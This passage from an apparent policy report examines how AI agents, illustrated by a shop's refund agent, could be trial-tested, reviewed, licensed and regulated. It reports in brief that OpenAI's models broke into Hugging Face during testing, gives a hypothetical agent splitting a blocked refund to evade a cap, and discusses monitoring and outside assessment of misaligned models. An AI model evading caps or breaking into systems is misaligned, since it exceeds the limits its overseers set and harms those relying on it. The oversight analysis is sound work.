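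The ten thousand turns covered only about 83 sessions per configuration. If a refund claim is a session, each of the 12 agents was tested on about 83 claims. A language model did the scoring, and good documentation could also raise an agent's overall score. One healthcare agent built on the weakest model failed its final exam but still scored 80 out of 100 because its documented controls were strong. A finance agent that passed the exam got the same score.

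*REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) examined whether automatically written tests would expose faults in AI agents. Language models wrote 180 test suites of 30 scenarios each, 5,400 in total, for banks, insurers and healthcare providers in the United States and Vietnam. The researchers prepared 25 faults to plant in the agents, such as reporting only cash payments above $15,000 when the rule sets the threshold at $10,000. A language model first predicted from the text whether a suite should expose each fault. The researchers then ran the suite against the faulty agent, and a language model judged whether the fault appeared.

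The judge's predictions disagreed with the results in about a third of cases, in both directions. The gap was widest for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The judge expected suites written by the strongest model to reveal 67% of these weaknesses, but they revealed only 20%. Chance variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. When Luong and Sanyal repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, two runs of the same suite agreed 91.7% of the time.

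The rules behind the tests were unreliable too. An audit of the 125 legal requirements the researchers had used found 24 that misstated the law in force and many more with outdated or unsuitable sources. It confirmed only 24 as correct, and those had been checked only by AI. A shop that generates thousands of test claims should therefore plant a few faults in a copy of its agent, such as a $400 limit instead of $200, to see whether the tests detect them. It should also have an employee read the returns policy that the tests rely on.

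### People, sites and equipment

For its pilot, NIST supplied the testing and scoring software, the scripts, the participants and the annotators. It also needed approval for research on people before enrolling anyone. For a full trial, a shop or its supplier would have to arrange all of this and also provide equipment that a chatbot test doesn't need.

A full-scale trial would first need about 33,000 people, if each makes ten claims. It would also need many sites if the agent's supplier wants to draw conclusions about every shop that uses it, because claims at one shop share an order database and a returns policy. If the correlation between claims at the same shop is only 0.0001, 300,000 claims spread over ten shops are equivalent to about 75,000 independent claims, rising to about 231,000 if they are spread over a hundred shops.

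Unless every claim is real, the agent also needs working copies of outside services, such as the payment system, customer email and parcel tracking. These copies must fail in realistic ways. For example, a payment service may time out after sending the money, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. ARIA required each chatbot to return to the same starting state between sessions. For the refund agent, each copied service must reset 300,000 times.

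With six steps per claim, the log would hold 1.8 million entries. Each entry should record which tool the agent used, what the tool returned and which version of the agent was running. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether an error came from an agent that the shop has since replaced.

The trial takes 15 months even at full volume. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, the trial will cover five agents, with about 60,000 claims each. The shop could ask the supplier to keep one version available until the trial ends, but it would then approve an agent that is more than a year old. Recruited participants could finish sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for something to break.

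The language model that scores the runs also has to stay the same throughout a trial. When Luong and Sanyal repeated their predictions with a newer model as judge, it gave the same verdict as before in only 143 of 180 cases. Some of the difference may be chance, but anyone who updates the judge halfway through a trial cannot tell whether a change in scores comes from the agent or the judge.

### Access for outside assessors

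An outside assessor who sees only the shop's summary has to trust its claim that no wrong payment occurred. To check the claim, the assessor needs the raw log, the payment records, the agent's instructions and a chance to run new tests. The shop can provide all of these, but it can't show how the developer trained the rented model or what the model did inside the developer's company, so part of the assessment has to happen at the developer's company.

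Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for an arrangement in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators.

The trials so far have been brief. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and METR and the research organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

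METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from agents the companies use internally. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is valuable because readers cannot otherwise judge what a redaction hides.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an assessor's access can change its conclusions. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring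 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviews also go out of date. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research. It then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised another if the published changes affected its opinion.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a more regular arrangement, in which developers work with METR to produce evidence and share it with the public. METR would examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse behaviour. It would also study whether internal agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. An assessor could test for undetected harm at the shop too, by trying to get a wrong refund past every check and seeing who notices.

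Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a removal affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the developer's board. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this takes staff time and exposes trade secrets, and they suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden. A few visits during the trial would probably be enough for a shop, because it has far less to inspect.

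### The price of 300,000 refund runs

If recruited people play the customers, most of the money for a full trial goes to people rather than computing. In one study, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), workers on the recruitment platform Prolific received £14 for three chat sessions lasting about 65 minutes in total, which is about £13, or roughly $17, an hour. The other figures below are placeholders that a shop can replace with its own. They assume that a refund conversation takes ten minutes and that a reviewer costs $30 an hour.

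| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300,000 conversations of 10 minutes, or 50,000 hours, at $17 | $850,000 |
| Human review | 300,000 reviews of 3 minutes, or 15,000 hours, at $30 | $450,000 |
| Copies of services, logs and automatic checks | One engineer for a year | $200,000 |
| Outside assessors | Two people for three months | $150,000 |
| Model use | 300,000 runs at 20 cents | $60,000 |
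| **Total** | | **$1,710,000** |

The 15,000 hours of review alone would occupy about nine people full-time for a year. Claims from the same person are correlated, and allowing for this raises the number of runs to about 327,000 and the cost by about $120,000.

Testing with real customers would save the shop the $850,000, because they bring their own claims. But the shop would have to wait 15 months and pay for any harm and for the safeguards that live testing requires. Real customers give better evidence than paid workers. The workers in the Prolific study had each completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks and had an approval rate of 98% or more, so they were probably more patient and better at following instructions than a customer whose kettle has just broken.

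Much of the cost recurs with each major update. Even if the shop counts each clean run of the old version as half a run of the new one, it needs another 150,000 runs, which would cost $680,000 for participants, review and model use.

A shop has no reason to spend this much to prevent wrong payments. An agent at the limit of one in 100,000 would make about three wrong payments in the whole trial, which would cost at most about $600 with the $200 cap. The large trial is worth considering for harms that money cannot easily repair, such as giving a customer's address to a violent former partner.

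Even then, the supplier is better able to pay than a single shop. The trial would cost each shop $1,710 if 1,000 shops split the bill. But the shared result would cover only what the shops have in common.

### What cheaper review leaves unchecked

Review is the easiest cost to cut, but each way of cutting it changes what the trial can show:

| Method | Human hours | What a clean result supports | What stays unchecked |
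|---|---|---|---|
| People review every run | 15,000 | A rate below 1 in 100,000, if they miss nothing | Harm that leaves no trace in the log |
| People review a random tenth | 1,500 | A rate below 1 in 10,000 | The other 270,000 runs |
| A program compares every payment with its order | Almost none | A rate below 1 in 100,000, for payments that don't match an order | Disclosed addresses, false promises and fraudsters with correct details |
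| An AI judge reads every run and people review the 2% that it flags | 300 | Depends on how many errors the judge catches | Whatever the judge misses |

Random sampling often misses rare errors. If the agent makes three serious errors in 300,000 runs, a reviewer who reads a random tenth of the runs has a 73% chance of missing all three.

An AI judge saves 98% of the reviewers' time and still covers every run. Suppose it catches a share *q* of serious errors, and people confirm none in *n* runs. The shop can then support a failure rate below about

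3/(*qn*)

If the judge catches 90% of errors, the limit is 1 in 90,000. If it catches half, the limit is 1 in 50,000, and the shop would need 600,000 runs to bring the limit back to 1 in 100,000. The same formula applies to human reviewers.

The shop can estimate *q* by planting serious errors and counting how many the judge flags. If the judge flags all 50 planted errors, *q* is above 94% with 95% confidence, as long as real errors are no harder to spot. This works much better than checking a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. If 3,000 such checks, taking 150 hours, found no errors, the shop could conclude only that the judge misses errors in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, and that limit is a hundred times too high.

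An AI judge can also be too lenient. In REGATTA, a financial expert checked 50 of the AI judge's predictions without knowing its verdicts. The expert and the judge agreed on 43. In all seven disagreements, the judge credited a test that the expert thought would not expose the fault. A shop should therefore instruct its judge to flag doubtful runs, even though people will then have more to read.

People also find some runs hard to judge. In the larger of the two sets of labels that NIST reports, annotators judging whether a chatbot broke its rules chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 cases, or 15%. At that rate, a full review of the shop's trial would leave 45,000 runs undecided, and reviewing each again would take another 2,250 hours. Reviewers should be able to settle many of these from the payment log, because seeing who received money is easier than deciding whether a sentence spoils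 a plot.

The cheapest sound arrangement is probably to have a program check all the payments, an AI judge read all the messages, and people review what either one flags. If the flags again cover 2% of runs and the shop plants 50 errors, human review costs about $9,000 instead of $450,000. A trial with recruited participants then costs about $1.27 million in total, two thirds of which is their pay.

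### Prototypes and requirements

The trials so far supply a prototype for most parts of a full trial, though at a much smaller scale:

| Requirement | Closest prototype | What a full trial would add |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers with gates | ARIA tested chatbots at three levels | Pass marks, and a consequence for failing |
| Ordinary users | 19 field testers behind ARIA's published scores; a plan for thousands from Schwartz and Waters | About 33,000 people with ten claims each |
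| Agents that act | Project Vend, with one shop for about a month | Many shops and a failure rate to measure |
| Number of runs | 1,000 sessions over 12 configurations by Bousetouane | 300,000 runs of one configuration |
| Tests that notice faults | 25 planted faults by Luong and Sanyal | Planted faults for every serious harm, and checked rules |
| Copies of outside services | ARIA's chatbots, which reset after each session | Payment, email and parcel services that also reset |
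| Review | Seven annotators for 508 dialogues at NIST | 15,000 hours, or an AI judge with a known miss rate |
| Outside access | Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, according to Charnock and colleagues | Raw logs, repeat visits and published findings |
| Time and updates | 18 months from ARIA's plan to its report | A result before the supplier replaces the model |

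## Staged testing of medicines and driverless cars

A trial of an AI agent with 33,000 people would be new, but companies already have to test medicines on people and driverless cars on public roads, in stages that a regulator controls. Most proposals for AI borrow from one of these two regimes. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who told a congressional hearing that AI needs a regime like the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's).

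The FDA's method is called approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Other agencies either require tests or block products, but not both. Combining the two gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods closely.

### The four phases of drug trials

Before the first human trial in the United States, the company tests the drug on animals and sends its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. An ethics board also has to approve the trial. The phases then usually look like this:

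| Phase | Question | Participants | Duration | Share that go on | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the drug safe enough to study further, and at what dose? | 20–100, often healthy | Several months | 52% | The company, unless the FDA halts the work |
| 2 | Does it seem to help patients, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 29% | The company, unless the FDA halts the work |
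| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 58% lead to an application, and the FDA approves 91% of those | The FDA |
| 4 | What happens in general use? | Several thousand | Often years | No fixed gate | The FDA, which can change the label or withdraw the drug |

The numbers of participants and the durations are typical figures from the FDA. The shares come from a study by the trade association BIO and its partners of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, about 15 reach Phase 3 and 8 reach the market, so most of the drugs that fail do so before the largest and most expensive trials.

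The results are credible largely because of how companies run the trials. Patients in the trial take the same molecule that the company later sells, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of people. Phase 3 trials usually also have a control group, which receives a placebo or the existing treatment. Many patients recover without help, so researchers have to compare the groups to see what the drug did.

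The company also names the main outcome in advance. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes and each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, a useless drug would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. Many large trials also have an independent committee of doctors and statisticians that reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The company usually doesn't see which group is doing better, so it can't end the trial when the drug happens to be ahead by luck.

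Even a good Phase 3 trial can miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug that damages the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trial is affected. Regulators therefore rely on Phase 4 trials and on reports from doctors and companies after approval, but companies often don't finish those trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies and had submitted another 8 for review.

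A drug company has less reason to hurry once it can sell the product, but it still has some reason to cooperate because it will need the FDA's approval for its next drug. An AI developer that releases several models a year would need a regulator's goodwill even more often.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The requirements for testing are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and those for commercial use are in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A company that wants to run driverless passenger cars goes through three permits:

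| Permit | Testing required beforehand | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads | Test on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver | Test with nobody in the driver's seat |
| Deployment | Another 50,000 miles without a driver | Operate commercially |

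Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, though up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states. During testing, the company can carry members of the public but can't charge them. To charge passengers later, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

The test miles have to cover the whole operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and hours the company designed the system for. With each application, the company also submits a description of its safety case, including its evidence on software, cybersecurity and operations. The DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

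During testing, the company sends the DMV its federal crash reports. Every month it also reports the miles driven, each system failure that made a safety driver take over, and each time a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane and a person had to move it.

California used to require companies to report every disengagement, meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode. The DMV dropped this measure because it mixed failures with routine and precautionary interventions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The shop's correction rate has a similar weakness because it counts every correction equally. California's new measure is more relevant, but the company has to decide what counts as a failure. One limit on this discretion is that the company must report a failure even if its simulations suggest that no crash would have followed.

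### What 50,000 miles can show

A hundred cars driving at 25 miles per hour would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company's cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times that distance, to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A car a hundred times as deadly as the average American driver would have about a 95% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone.

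The required miles are much better at revealing common problems. If a car gets stuck once every 1,000 miles, the company should see about 50 cases. If it never gets stuck, the rule of three supports a rate below one in about 17,000 miles. This assumes that the software stayed the same, but the mileage requirement doesn't restrict the miles to one version.

The rules also set no maximum number of crashes. The DMV has to be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", and it judges this from the miles, the reports and the safety case together. The required mileage is a minimum amount of experience, like the hours a student pilot has to fly before taking the test.

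Much stronger evidence comes after launch. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver, more than 1,100 times the 50,000 miles required. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, compared those miles with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse. This is good evidence on serious injuries, though it comes from the company and covers many versions of the software. The cars had still driven too few miles to establish whether they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

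This approach exposes the public to some of the risk while the evidence accumulates, so the regulator has to be able to act quickly. Cruise had passed the required stages of testing before one of its driverless cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car had knocked her into its path, and the Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

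Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also restrict a company without fully suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars, their area or their hours, or require a person in the vehicle again. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it fixed the problem. The shop could restrict its agent in the same way, by lowering the daily cap or returning one type of claim to a clerk while the agent continues with the rest.

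### How well the comparison fits agents

The refund agent resembles a driverless car more than a medicine, but it differs from both in ways that matter for a trial:

| Feature | Medicine | Driverless car | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | The molecule stays the same | The software changes | The supplier may change the model every few weeks |
| Outcome | One main outcome, named in advance | Crashes and failures per mile | Wrong payments and disclosures |
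| Adversaries | Rare | Some | Fraudsters from the first week |
| Copies | Patients react largely independently | Cars share software | Many shops share a model |
| People outside the trial | Usually little affected | Pedestrians and other drivers | People whose names a fraudster uses |

A Phase 3 trial takes one to four years, so it could not finish if the product changed every few weeks. Supporters of staged testing can reply that car software also changes and California still regulates it. According to the California DMV, a privately owned car may not drive itself until it has the latest updates that its manufacturer has validated and released.

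California manages this by controlling changes to the operating conditions. A company needs an amended permit and another 25,000 test miles to change the level of automation, road type, area, operating hours or vehicle model, to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or to remove a restriction such as a ban on driving in fog. A software update alone isn't on the list. The DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but it dropped the proposal after commenters said that "material" was unclear and the work would be a burden.

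The reply is right that regulation doesn't require a fixed product. For the shop, a similar list might include a higher refund limit, a new language, a new tool and running at night when no employee is on duty. It should also include a new model, because replacing the model can change how the agent handles every kind of claim, even if its permissions stay the same.

If the shop followed California's ratio, it would test a new model on 1,500 claims, half the original 3,000. Alone, 1,500 claims handled without error support only a limit of one error in 500. To support the original limit of one in 1,000, the shop would have to count each of the original 3,000 claims as half a new one, which is reasonable only if the two models behave alike.

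Carpenter and Ezell raise the related difficulty that almost anyone who uses a model can alter its risks by training it further or adding scaffolding. A car company usually controls the whole system, whereas the shop controls the tools and instructions and its supplier controls the model. If only the shop needed a permit, it would be responsible for model changes it can't inspect, and the supplier can't test every shop's tools. Both would therefore need duties, and the supplier would have to announce model changes before making them.

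The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a driverless car must be unable to drive itself outside its design domain. A general assistant that can use email, a browser and a bank account has no comparable boundary and no single outcome to count. Researchers know how to look for liver damage in a drug trial, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that the possible harms from the most advanced AI are much harder to list. They compare red teaming to bank stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

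This objection is strong against a single approval for everything a model can do, but much weaker against approval for one use. The refund agent has a short list of tools, and the shop can count payments to the wrong person. A regulator could approve a model for refunds and still require separate tests before allowing it to run a payroll. Software would then have to enforce that limit, because a customer's message might override an instruction to handle only refunds.

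**Adversaries.** A fraudster can wait until a trial is over before attacking, whereas a patient's liver reacts to a drug whether or not the FDA has approved it. Antibiotics are a partial parallel, since bacteria become resistant as more people take the drugs. Doctors respond by tracking resistance and holding some antibiotics back. The shop likewise has to keep looking for new frauds and be ready to withdraw permissions.

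Copies of the same software can fail together. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because they shared a flaw. California now requires companies to include in their monthly reports whether several of their cars got stuck close together at the same time. With AI agents, a shared flaw can affect many businesses at once. If 1,000 shops use the same model, each with a cap of $3,000 a day, a trick that works on all of them could cost $3 million in one day, even though no shop would lose more than its cap.

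A trial at one shop can't measure this risk. The supplier can reduce it by releasing a new model to 10 shops, then 100, then the rest, and by keeping the old version ready. This is slower, and shops waiting for a security fix may object, so urgent fixes need a faster route.

Drug trials rely heavily on informed consent because participants bear most of the risk. Tests of driverless cars also put pedestrians at risk, and they can't give informed consent to every test car, so California protects them in other ways. A testing company must be able to pay at least $5 million in damages. It must notify local authorities before it tests without a driver. Its staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and it must direct its cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of a request.

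Besides its compensation fund, the shop could staff a phone line while the agent is running. But victims of an agent may never learn that they were harmed, unlike most people hit by a car. Evidence gathered after launch is therefore weaker for agents than for cars unless someone searches the logs for harm.

Approval before sale also comes too late for some AI risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually goes unused, whereas someone can steal an unreleased model or use it unsafely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Unlike a shop's refund agent, the most capable models may therefore need controls on testing as well as on release.

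### Licensing clinical AI like a physician

Medicine offers another model in the way it licenses people. Eric Bressman, a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's health-policy institute, argued in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025 that regulators should treat generative AI in health care like a human clinician, who needs a licence and supervision. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel set out a fuller version in *JAMA*. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of an AI that provides primary care in a rural clinic:

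1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It has to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works under supervision in the clinic, much like a resident physician. Human clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. For example, it might take medical histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe. It passes serious cases and those outside its range to a person.
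4. The licence expires after one or two years. Monitoring continues throughout.

A new federal office would run the scheme and charge developers fees. The clinic would also have duties. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for detecting a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show that a supplier's good results don't guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. He also argues that reviewing only the model misses much of the clinical risk, which arises where the model is used.

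The proposal would license an AI for stated uses, as with a drug, and require supervised work before independent work, as with a driverless car. This approach suits an AI better than a drug trial does because the supervised period can test the complete system in the clinic. That period could also include a control group if the clinic randomly assigned consenting patients to the AI or to a physician.

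The exam is the weakest step. Examiners can't assume that an AI that passes also has the ordinary abilities they take for granted in a person, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or has misunderstood a question. Leading models have also done well on medical exams for years. Most of the useful evidence would have to come from supervised practice, which works only if the clinicians stay attentive. Bressman himself lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the risks that health systems should study.

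AI can't relieve a shortage of doctors if doctors must supervise every case. Bergman argues that AI which only assists clinicians is limited by the number of clinicians, and that only AI working with little or no supervision can add capacity. The check between supervised and independent practice therefore matters most, but the interview doesn't specify a number of patients for it.

Suppose an AI treats 1,000 patients under supervision without a serious error. This supports an error rate below about one in 333. At a rate of one in 333, a physician who saw 20 patients a day would make a serious error about once in 17 working days, while an AI that saw 10,000 patients a day would make about 30 every day. A human licence implicitly limits volume because one person can see only so many patients, but a licence for an AI would have to state a limit and raise it only as the evidence grew.

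Licensing would also have to account for model updates. If the developer changed the model every six weeks, a one-year licence would cover eight or nine versions, and only the first would have worked under supervision. Each new version should first work under supervision with a smaller number of patients before it replaces the old one.

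## Proposals and laws on testing agents before release

The plan to license clinical AI is one of many proposals for testing AI before people depend on it. These proposals differ in what a developer would have to show, who would run the tests, and what would happen if the AI failed, from a line in a published report to a ban on release. Most of the laws and bills apply to the models that a few large companies train. Researchers have gone further than lawmakers towards rules for agents.

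### Tests and limits based on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to set tests according to how much agency an agent has, measured along three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how firmly the agent keeps to its own preferences whatever the task requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying after a setback. For example, a very persistent refund agent might respond to a blocked $260 refund by splitting it into two smaller ones. Feng and colleagues use "agency" differently, to mean the tools an agent can access.

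Boddy and Joseph would read these qualities from the model's internal activity, because an agent that wants to deceive its overseers can more easily control what it says and does. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers record the model's activity in scenarios that call for more or less of a quality, such as persistence. They use the recordings to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the quality from the activity.
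2. The operator chooses a target between −1 and 1 for each quality.
3. While the agent runs, software changes the activity *h* at selected layers of the network to *h* + α*v*. Here *v* is the direction in which activity shifts when the quality increases, and α is the strength of the push. The software adjusts α until a second probe's reading matches the target.

The result would be a set of "agency sliders". A regulator could then require testers to attack an agent before release to see whether it stays controllable and within its permitted level of agency. Sensitive fields could have lower limits, and insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Nobody would be allowed to develop or deploy an agent above a hard ceiling.

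Boddy and Joseph leave out most of what a gate needs, including limits for the fields, a number of test runs and a tester. They acknowledge that the sliders still need empirical validation. They measure α in standard deviations of the probe's reading to make settings comparable across models, but one standard deviation may correspond to a large change in behaviour in one model and a small one in another. The shop can't change the internal activity of a model it rents, so its supplier would have to offer the sliders. An autonomy certificate avoids that problem because the issuer tests how the finished agent behaves.

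### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most capable models, based on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any model whose training would use more computing than a set threshold would go through four stages:

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timeline, estimates how the model's capabilities will progress and agrees on safety and security measures that the regulator can verify.
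2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer and the regulator check the results of the experiments against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card. This sets the conditions under which the developer may release the model and the safeguards it must maintain afterwards.

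The deployment card resembles an operating envelope, though it applies to a model rather than an agent. The proposal's main gap is the list of requirements, without which a regulator could copy the whole procedure and still not know what a model has to do to pass. *Certified Safe* names writing a complete and testable list as one of its five main challenges, and finding reliable experiments for each item as another.

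In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes phasing in a similar scheme. Developers would first share their own safety tests, then admit independent testers, and eventually need a regulator's permission to release high-risk models. If a model failed, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, and then reconsider its release.

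### Validated deployment

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, comes closest to a tiered regime for agents. One of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents, "validated deployment", is that tests and release criteria should become stricter as an agent gets more autonomy, more sensitive work or a wider range of abilities. The criteria should also cover updates and withdrawal.

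The principle divides the work among three parties. The agent's developer builds the test environments and the grading. The organisation that deploys the agent decides how much autonomy to allow and when to increase or reduce it. Outside evaluators then check that the agent meets the criteria in changing, realistic environments. If the shop bought its agent from a software company, the company would test it on simulated claims, the shop would choose the $200 limit, and an evaluator would test the agent with that limit in place.

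The Consensus also makes real-world trials of how AI affects mental health a research priority, with a gradual rollout like that of a new drug. Such trials are close to field tests in this report's sense, but they cover only one kind of harm, and the Consensus does not make them a condition of release.

The Consensus is not a policy document, so a failed test has no legal effect. It also sets no thresholds and doesn't specify which agents need an outside evaluator. The shop could adopt the principle in full and still set itself a very easy test.

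### Voluntary tests and auditors in the United States

An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House completed the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are meant to take place before a model is released to the public, but companies can decline to take part. The tests measure one dangerous ability of the model and don't measure whether an agent built on it would, for example, pay the right customer.

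On September 29, several AI companies signed a wider set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls that the auditors will check the companies against are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

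An auditor of internal controls checks whether a company follows sound procedures, which is different from testing what its agents do. The difference matters less if the auditor can see incident logs and rerun tests.

Companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require approval for each release, and argues that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

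### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress, which had passed none of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The most detailed text is that of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its version of July 22. It covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Duties depend on the size of the developer:

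| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed verifier |

The think tank FAI explains that the auditor certifies that the company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether following the framework would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Without the verifier, a company could pass by writing a weak framework and following it.

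The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps with weapons, commits a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Under the bill, a developer has reduced the risk enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

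This standard could permit the release of a model that might cause a disaster. A model that would bring $10 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $5 billion. The result also depends on the 1% estimate, which nobody could measure by counting failures, because a regulator can't wait for disasters to happen.

Verifiers would propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence, so they could choose to run field tests but wouldn't have to. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a defender of the bill's June predecessor compared its verification to an independent crash test. The comparison fits the July text poorly because a crash test examines the product, while the July text defines an assessment as a review of the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards.

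Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Like FRONTIER, the bill would rely on independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A model that failed testing would therefore stay off the market, whereas under FRONTIER the government would intervene only for what FAI describes as an imminent catastrophic risk.

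The SAFE AI Act would give the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The sponsors released an outline in November and are still asking for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

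The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. A developer that replaces its model every three months would release six versions in that time.

In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

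### California and the European Union

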